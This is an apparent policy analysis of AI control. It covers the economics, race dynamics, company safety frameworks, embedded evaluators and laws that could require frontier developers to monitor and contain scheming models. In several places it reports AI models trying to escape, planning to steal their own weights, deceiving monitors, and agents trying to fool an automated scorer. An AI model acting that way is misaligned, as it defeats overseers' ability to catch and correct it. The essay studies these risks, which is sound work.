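In 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research conceded that asking a company to stop using a model that has tried to escape might seem "absurdly weak". But they wanted companies to promise this in advance, because after an escape attempt many people with a stake in the model would be deeply opposed to stopping. For example, customers' contracts might penalize the company for withdrawing the model.

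Shlegeris later became more doubtful. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, he recalls that work on control began in mid-2023, when people seemed to want regulation and companies were half-seriously discussing outside review of their safety arguments. He now thinks developers won't necessarily stop even if they find strong evidence that their models are trying to escape. Continuing might even be justified if the model's work would greatly reduce the danger from AI that others are already running, so a developer might cite careless rivals as a reason to ignore its own evidence.

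He also set out the minimum a reasonable company should do after finding a schemer among its production models. It should disclose the finding and halt virtually all use of every model at least as capable. It should resume only if independent experts with no conflict of interest judge that resuming is the best way for the company to reduce risk. He guesses that companies deploying known schemers won't be that responsible.

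If a company catches its AI trying to escape, its rivals can dismiss the evidence more easily than it can. Shlegeris pointed out in 2025 that a company wanting to race ahead could suggest that its competitor had rigged the model's training to produce the escape attempt. Rigging would be easy, and nobody could prove it hadn't happened. Skeptics could also say that AI sometimes does weird things. Even Shlegeris might not change his mind very much, because he expected to put the chance of misalignment at about 30% by then, and becoming certain would raise that roughly threefold.

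### Could control hide the warnings?

Some critics argued in 2025 that control might raise existential risk. Suppose alignment is failing and a model tries to break out. Without control, it might do so clumsily, causing visible damage that frightens governments into acting while models are still weak enough to stop. If control catches the attempt, the result is an alert, an internal investigation and perhaps a brief mention in a technical report. The company fixes the immediate problem, few outsiders are alarmed, and development continues until there is a model that control can't contain.

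There is some precedent for companies dismissing quiet warnings. *Can we just pull the plug?*, online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that companies kept models online after seeing them plan to steal their own weights. It says the companies found reasons to discount each case, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

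A rough calculation shows when the critics would be right. Suppose all five developers' models are misaligned. Without control, the first developer's model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 40% chance of causing a lesser public accident, and half of such accidents persuade the four rivals to adopt control. With control, that model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 60% chance of being caught misbehaving, but only a tenth of these catches persuade the rivals. The chance that any of the five models causes a catastrophe is about 59% whether or not the first developer adopts control, because control makes its own model safer but makes its rivals less likely to adopt control. If a quarter of catches persuaded the rivals, the first developer would lower that chance to 55% by adopting control.

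The numbers are invented, but they suggest that it matters how convincing an adopter's catches are. The adopter can make them more convincing by publishing the record of an attempt, letting outsiders examine it and telling governments promptly. But it also has reasons to keep quiet. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company's lawyers may conclude that it should write down as little as possible about such incidents.

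Another reply is that if damage is useful because it alerts people to the danger, as the critics argue, then releasing the weights of very powerful models and letting them cause harm would seem even better. One participant in the 2025 debate granted that this view was coherent but expected that acting on it would kill a great many people. It might also fail to bring about a slowdown, which is hardly possible once anyone can run a model that automates AI research.

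The objection is much weaker when rivals don't adopt control, because one developer's control suppresses only that developer's accidents. Careless companies will still have accidents, and these can prompt other companies to respond. The incident that most alarmed the industry in 2026 drew its strongest response from a competitor of the company where it happened.

### What the July attack changed

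The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of how such evidence spreads, although Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI's safeguards did not. It was the kind of public failure that the critics thought might be needed, and METR's investigation gave other companies an account that didn't depend on OpenAI's claims.

The attack helped change the mind of a rival's chief executive. In September, Amodei named it as one of two developments that had convinced him that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, so his concern was how the agents had behaved and what stronger ones could do. Without waiting for anyone else, he also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access inside the company.

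Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Altman said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, which had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express). If so, OpenAI was already discussing it before Amodei published anything, because of the attack or something else.

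Governments were harder to persuade. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Romero reports that the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The American company that proposed the slowdown also supported chip restrictions on China, so Chinese officials had a reason to distrust the proposal whatever they thought of the evidence. The White House did take steps in September toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

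Trump's refusal concerned the pace of development, but he was willing to support more checking. On September 29 he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Signatories agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. One clause covers preventing unintentional hacking by models, much like what had happened in July.

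The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could satisfy it with monitoring that a scheming model would easily defeat.

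The companies then did much less than their leaders had endorsed. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring, and both it and Anthropic brought in outside assessors. Both also released stronger flagship models in November. Amodei's idea of pacing doesn't rule out such releases, since he wants companies to take adequate time over safety, not to halt. But he also thinks American companies shouldn't slow down on their own while Chinese developers are free to advance, and no company visibly slowed down.

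The episode counts against one part of the critics' case. The incident did little damage but still led to new monitoring, new access for outsiders and a presidential accord within three months, so a warning apparently doesn't have to be deadly to get a response. However, an outside victim announced this incident. If a developer quietly caught a model inside its own data center, there would be no outside victim, and the developer would have to choose to make the case public.

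### The "race to the top"

Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful developer can influence the rest of the industry by example. In what he calls a race to the top, a developer shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to match it. He rejects the reading of the phrase as a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

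His most concrete example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate this influence because it is decentralized.

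Amodei has a stake in this theory, since it justifies his company's existence, and he offers no figures. The mechanism is still plausible because frontier developers compete for the same few researchers, and managers would notice if several left for the same stated reason.

One developer's example should influence rivals most when outsiders can see the practice. Job candidates, customers and reporters can read a published safety policy, but they can't tell from outside whether a company's monitoring would stop a scheming model. This is a particular problem for control because two companies can describe their measures in the same words when only one has tested them seriously. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting how well each company has tested its measures.

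### What spread and what did not

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of one developer's example changing what rivals do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, setting out which dangerous capabilities it would test for and which protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. The frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws bind companies that might never have followed Anthropic's example.

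The eleven frameworks do not show that eleven companies have adopted control. Each company wrote its own thresholds and could revise them. Anthropic revised its own. In 2023 it promised to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model without fully meeting that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already replaced the original commitment.

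The most demanding part of Anthropic's framework was a commitment to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place. Binding commitments of that kind did not spread. Even Anthropic's had an exception if a competitor was pressing ahead without similar safeguards, and the company dropped the commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Companies can copy a rival's weaker rules as well as its stricter ones, and perhaps more readily, since relaxing a rule saves money.

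Embedded evaluators fall somewhere in between, because a company that hosts them gives up some secrecy and accepts some embarrassment but needn't delay a release. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly dispute the redactions.

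A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task, such as checking whether models could covertly work against the company. Critics say the organizations have much narrower access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

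The program is still a real change from OpenAI's earlier practice. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

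### How much did Anthropic's example cause?

The main evidence of influence is timing. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman promised employee-like access on September 12 in response to Anthropic's pledge. His wording was close to Amodei's, and it's hard to see why else he would have chosen it that week.

But OpenAI was already moving in that direction. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described its use of independent assessors. METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, before Amodei's essay, with access to its code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring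 system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

That pilot began five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack could explain much of what both companies did. They also faced political pressure. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said the program supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

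Anthropic's example probably affected what OpenAI promised more than what it delivered. Even without that example, OpenAI would likely have had some outside assessors by the end of 2026, given the pilot, the accord and the public attention. But the example gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to. Von Arx could object to the missing Slack access because Altman had promised employee-like access, and a month earlier Anthropic had shown that a frontier developer could give outsiders something close to it.

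The frameworks are better evidence of influence, since Anthropic's came first and others copied its structure. But governments were becoming interested in AI safety in 2023, and companies may have wanted a policy to show them.

### Does the adopter have to lead?

Amodei says that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that it also works to some extent for a follower. The record fits this. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best public model, but Anthropic's framework still spread. In the fall of 2026, the two companies were almost level when OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators.

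Both practices were a fairly light burden, though, and the spread of heavier ones may depend more on who adopts them first. If a leader adopts strict control and stays ahead, its rivals can no longer say that control is ruinous, but a follower that adopts it and falls further behind gives them an argument for refusing. An adopter might therefore want to stay ahead to keep its influence, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A faster race could plausibly increase the risk from rivals' systems enough to cancel the gain from the adopter's own control.

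A developer's influence also varies by rival. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same staff and customers, whereas a Chinese developer of open-weight models mostly hires elsewhere and answers to a government that has dismissed the proposal. There is more hope of influencing a careless leading developer in the same country. Its customers may stay for the better model whatever a smaller competitor does, but it recruits from the same pool of researchers, some of whom could refuse to join without serious control measures.

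## What does adopting control alone cost, and can it backfire?

A developer that adopts control measures alone takes on four burdens that its competitors avoid. It needs compute to run monitors, and staff to build safeguards and investigate alerts. Its model does less useful work if it has fewer permissions or has to wait for approval. Setting up and testing the measures also takes time, three months in Redwood Research's illustrative timetable. Rivals are more likely to copy the measures if these burdens are small.

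### What the public figures cover

Companies rarely report the cost of control separately from that of other safety work. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten safety*. The company had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses its stock market prospectus. The moves affect perhaps 3% of the workforce. Most of the employees already moved came from the teams that train and run new models, so the effect on research is probably larger than that share suggests.

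There are also some examples of lost usefulness. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. Those safeguards are meant to stop people misusing the model, so they are weak evidence of how much usefulness is lost by guarding against the model itself. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) gives a closer example, quoting Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it strengthened monitoring and controls. He called such delays costly but gave no figure.

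### Control is cheaper than a pause

A developer that controls its model loses some of the model's output but keeps the rest, including any defensive work and safety research, whereas a pause stops all the affected work for as long as it lasts.

Suppose control measures slow the adopter's research by 10%. After a year, the adopter is about five weeks behind where it would have been. Halting all research for six weeks would delay it slightly more. Leaving a finished model idle for three months while staff set up its safeguards would delay it much more than either, so an adopter has good reason to build the safeguards before the model is ready.

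### How much could a small safety team get?

At a careless company, control work may be limited to the resources a few worried employees can obtain. Shlegeris imagined ten of them with 3% of the company's compute, and readers of *Ten people on the inside* disputed the number. A participant who had argued for 3% explained that ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1% by headcount, but might get more because the company could also justify much of their work, such as monitoring internal use, on other grounds.

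The commenter who guessed 0.3% also started from 1% but adjusted it downward, because a safety team is not a heavy user of compute and its work is presumably less useful to the company than other researchers' work. Another reader thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its team for aligning superintelligent AI, the superalignment team, before withdrawing the promise.

A rough calculation shows what the difference would mean. Suppose a company uses half its compute to run a suspect model internally, and a trusted monitor that needs a twentieth as much compute checks everything the model does. Full monitoring then takes 2.5% of the company's compute. A team with 3% can check everything, a team with 1% can check two fifths of the activity, and a team with 0.3% can check about an eighth, though it could choose the riskiest eighth.

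The commenter who guessed 0.3% also doubted that safeguards could avoid disrupting other people's work, because in a large company even getting information from another team interrupts that team. Another reader added that systems often barely work, so staff will resist any change that might break them. Someone defending the scenario replied that this view relied too much on experience at Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated.

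OpenAI's decision after the July attack to monitor most internal use suggests that companies will accept some monitoring, at least after a scare. Ten people with little influence seem less likely to persuade a company to make its researchers wait for approval.

### How caution could backfire

Falling behind could cost the adopter money and also make the world less safe. Anthropic made this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its February rewrite of its safety framework. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept the argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy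 Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

Each step of the argument is plausible, but none is certain. If several developers are equally advanced, one company's pause doesn't make the others faster. It might reduce the pressure on them, since Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. A developer that falls behind can no longer study the most capable models, which matters for safety research. But it can still find many software flaws with older models, and it would probably keep some influence, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it trailed OpenAI.

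The argument is also about pausing, and control slows a developer less than a pause would. In the five-developer example, each rival's risk would have to rise from 4% to about 4.7% to cancel the adopter's gain. A 10% slowdown at one company seems unlikely to raise every rival's risk that much. A year's pause might, especially if the company that paused had been the main source of the safety methods the others used.

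### What Anthropic promises to do alone

The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Two of its capability thresholds bear directly on misaligned models:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models with sensitive access that could plausibly commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, probably using restrictions, code review and monitoring |
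| Models that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs, test alignment and pursue ambitious security projects | Protect weights from the strongest state-backed thieves, limit even the most privileged insiders, and argue strongly that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

In the first row, most of what this report calls control is in the industry column. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. In the second row, Anthropic's own plan includes a large monitoring program, but the hardest security requirement depends on what others do.

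Anthropic may still proceed when industry-wide risk is high, on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. If it does, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must approve the risk report.

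Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
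- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. It will delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better measure.** If Anthropic could match a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

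The first two commitments don't apply when a careless rival has an equally capable model, because Anthropic then isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. Only the third could still require anything, but a careless rival is unlikely to have the better safeguard. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

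### Was the rewrite justified?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, argues that the old version would soon have required security that the company could not achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect was similar. The old policy implied protecting weights from state-backed thieves once models reached capabilities that the company's leaders thought reasonably likely within two years.

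Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade others. There may be a long period when developers can't show that their models are safe and nobody can convincingly show that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks a pause could someday be the best way to warn others, but he doesn't want to promise one in advance. He would rather reduce risk as much as possible for a given business cost, which favors cheap monitoring over a long pause.

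Williams and Freund, who published their assessment through the research organization GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures, so the company had a reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund would rather have a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it won't fulfill.

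Williams and Freund still saw a real loss, because pausing would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted action on the collective problem. Anthropic also now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started with demanding ones and could relax them if rivals did less. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for safety, and that a company that blames a collective action problem should have been pushing harder for regulation.

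In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the policy. He argues that Anthropic races toward superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, which encourages others to race on both. The safety gains don't justify encouraging the race to superintelligence if, as he believes, even the best safety practice available is "woefully inadequate".

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone, though it will accept embedded evaluators. He also takes it to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Staying near the frontier is therefore both Anthropic's stated safety strategy and its business plan, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one is behind a decision not to slow down.

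### If every developer reasons this way

Any developer can argue that slowing down would give the lead to someone worse. A simple game shows how this reasoning can go wrong even if the developers distrust each other only slightly.

Suppose two developers each plan to deploy a powerful model in 12 months, and whichever deploys first determines the outcome. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if they deploy now and falls by one percentage point with each month of safety work, so it would be 8% on the planned date. Each developer believes the other's model would be three percentage points riskier than its own.

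If both keep to the plan, each has an even chance of being first, so each developer estimates the risk at 8% plus half of three points, or 9.5%. Deploying a month early would make a developer certain to be first, with a risk of 9%, so both move to month 11. Each then has the same reason to move to month 10, and this continues until both deploy immediately with a 20% risk, an outcome both consider worse than the original plan.

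Game theorists call this preemption. In this example, it happens whenever each developer thinks the other is more than two points riskier, because half that difference exceeds the one-point penalty for moving a month earlier.

The game also gives a reason not to race. If one developer gave up the race and the other believed it, the other would have no reason to hurry. It would deploy after 12 months with a risk of 8%, or 11% by the estimate of the developer that gave up, both much lower than 20%. But if one of five developers withdraws, four are still racing, and a company that doubts its rivals are careful may not trust them to use the extra time for safety.

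Deploying a month earlier seldom decides everything, so real developers are not quite in this position. If they could watch each other's progress and respond at once, moving early would gain little. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggested that companies find ways to prove how far ahead they are without helping others catch up, and combine this with enforceable promises to yield. Embedded evaluators might provide some of that proof.

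Control lowers the risk of deploying on any given date without delaying deployment much, so a developer can benefit even if it expects its rivals to keep racing.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

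Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, so customers saw no slowdown at the time.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This gives people time to study the model before it influences its successors. During the wait, staff can use the model for security and safety research if the company judges it safe for internal use. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

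The wait should set progress back by less than 14 days, because research can continue with the previous model. If the wait had applied to all three internal models that Anthropic finished between July and October, the newest model would have been unavailable for capabilities research for 42 days out of roughly 120. Anthropic would have lost the extra progress that each new model could have made over its predecessor on those days.

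The third step was to hold back the general release of some new models until Anthropic had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. That protects against harmful users more than against a scheming model. The 14-day wait and the limits on internal deployment are closest to control, while the training delay is a partial pause.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is sufficient. The author still believes the schedule did change, because the October prospectus had disclosed a training delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

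### What did the delay cost?

The clearest drawback of adopting control alone is delay. Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. The same delay also sets a developer back further than it would have a year or two ago. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, they now improve as much in six weeks as they used to in about three months.

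The net loss could be smaller because the chips meant for pretraining can do other work in the meantime, and better security might prevent a theft that would set Anthropic back far more than six weeks. OpenAI, its closest rival, may have lost time too. It paused some training earlier in the year after the attack on Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

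Lost revenue is harder to estimate. The prospectus warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind competitors, but a delay doesn't stop sales of existing models. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost roughly $800 million. The 10% is an assumption, and the loss would be much larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

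The stock market gives no usable estimate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't mean that investors valued the delay, for several reasons:

- The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so part of the news was old.
- Tech Trenches reports that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.
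- Amodei's essay covered much else. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day after investors noticed a passage about Anthropic replacing outside software with its own, as Mynavi News reports.

The larger fall in Anthropic's value is no better a measure. The company reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, November 19, and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. AI shares in general were falling in those weeks, and a newly listed stock often moves sharply while investors work out what it is worth.

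The delay's effect on competition should become easier to see in 2027, when the next model comes out and people can compare it with rivals' models. The comparison still won't show how the model would have ranked if training had started in November.

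## Can law or standards make every frontier developer adopt control?

A developer that slows down for safety, as Anthropic did in November, bears the burden alone, while everyone whom a catastrophe would harm shares the benefit. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of going first. To achieve much, the rule would have to be one that a careless company can't satisfy with paperwork alone, and it would have to apply to developers in more than one country.

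### When a promise is enough

Suppose each of five developers would pay $1 billion to lower the total risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. In the earlier example where they share a 20% chance of misalignment, the first developer to adopt control lowers the total risk by 1.2 points, so control is worth $1.2 billion to it. The last to adopt lowers the risk by 2.4 points, which is worth $2.4 billion to that developer. If all five adopt together, the risk falls by 8.9 points, which is worth $8.9 billion to each of them.

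The kind of rule the five companies need depends on what control costs each of them. If it costs less than $1.2 billion, they will all adopt it without a rule. If it costs $2 billion, no company wants to go first, but each would keep using control once the other four have adopted it. A voluntary standard might then be enough, as long as each company can see that the others are following it. If it costs $5 billion, all five would still prefer universal adoption to none, but each does better by dropping out while the others continue, so only an enforced rule would keep them all using it.

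These sums include only the value to developers of avoiding a catastrophe. Most of the people at risk are outside those companies, so control could be worth requiring even if it cost developers more than they would agree to pay.

A common rule could also reduce the burden of control, because part of that burden is losing ground to rivals. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Security might become less burdensome too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* notes that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

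### What should a rule require?

The simplest rule would name particular measures, such as logging everything internal models do and having a trusted model review the logs. An inspector can easily check that the logs exist, but a company could comply with a monitor that a scheming model would fool. A list written for today's models might also do little to control later ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need.

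Anthropic would instead require developers to make a strong argument that their models won't commit catastrophic sabotage, and let them choose the safeguards. Developers disagree about what counts as a strong argument, so Anthropic wants third parties to review the arguments and decide which are adequate. Once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the reviewers would have to consider whether the model had manipulated the evidence about itself.

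Outside testing would provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Most outside tests measure what a model can do shortly before its release, when the developer may already have been using it internally for months. Tests of control would have to start earlier, and the testers would attack the safeguards around the model as well as question the model. Altman has accepted part of this point. According to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said in September that older safety frameworks concentrated on deploying finished models, and that OpenAI now writes safety cases before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable.

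Embedded evaluators could check that a company keeps using its safeguards between tests. A law could set the minimum access evaluators get, which companies now negotiate for themselves. Mowshowitz observes that developers have not given evaluators all the access an employee has, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Evaluators also need to report to someone who can force a change.

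A law or standard must also specify whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers instead of particular models, because legal thresholds based on training compute can soon go out of date and a system's risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Their approach suits control, since duties placed on a company can cover models it never releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines the two approaches and would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

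### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating control. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

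The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior. A company's lawyers could dispute whether the July attack met this definition, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer during a test of their hacking skills.

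SB 53 sets no minimum standard of control. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it can write an undemanding one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in its final form. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee developers.

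The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. The code lists loss of control among the risks they must assess, and its security measures cover attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to the company. The Act's duties cover models that a company puts on the European market, so a model used only for the company's own research can fall outside them.

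The US executive order of June 2026 doesn't fill that gap. It set up voluntary government access to advanced models up to 30 days before their public release. The blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026) notes that the order's other provisions, which include classified tests of hacking ability and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, concern cybersecurity and national security, not safety more broadly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing, including for loss of control and automated research.

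The federal government does not need a new law to force a developer to suspend a model. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But no federal statute specifies what a developer must prove about its control measures.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has several proposals to consider. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act appeared in the summer. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes in some detail.

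Anthropic's draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and models. A developer could pay its evaluator, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

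The word "imminent" makes this a poor tool for requiring control. A scheming model might behave well for months, and evaluators might find that a company's monitoring was ineffective without finding any sign that the model was about to act. The government would need another power to make the company fix its monitoring. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

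### Does the White House Accord bind anyone?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary September 29 agreement, covers more of a model's life than the June order does, because signatories promise to monitor models during training as well as deployment. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* does not mention a model sabotaging research or tampering with its successor, but a signatory could reasonably treat those as alignment problems, which it has promised to monitor.

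The accord applies to the three leading American developers, as well as Meta and xAI. It does not apply to Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or to any Chinese developer.

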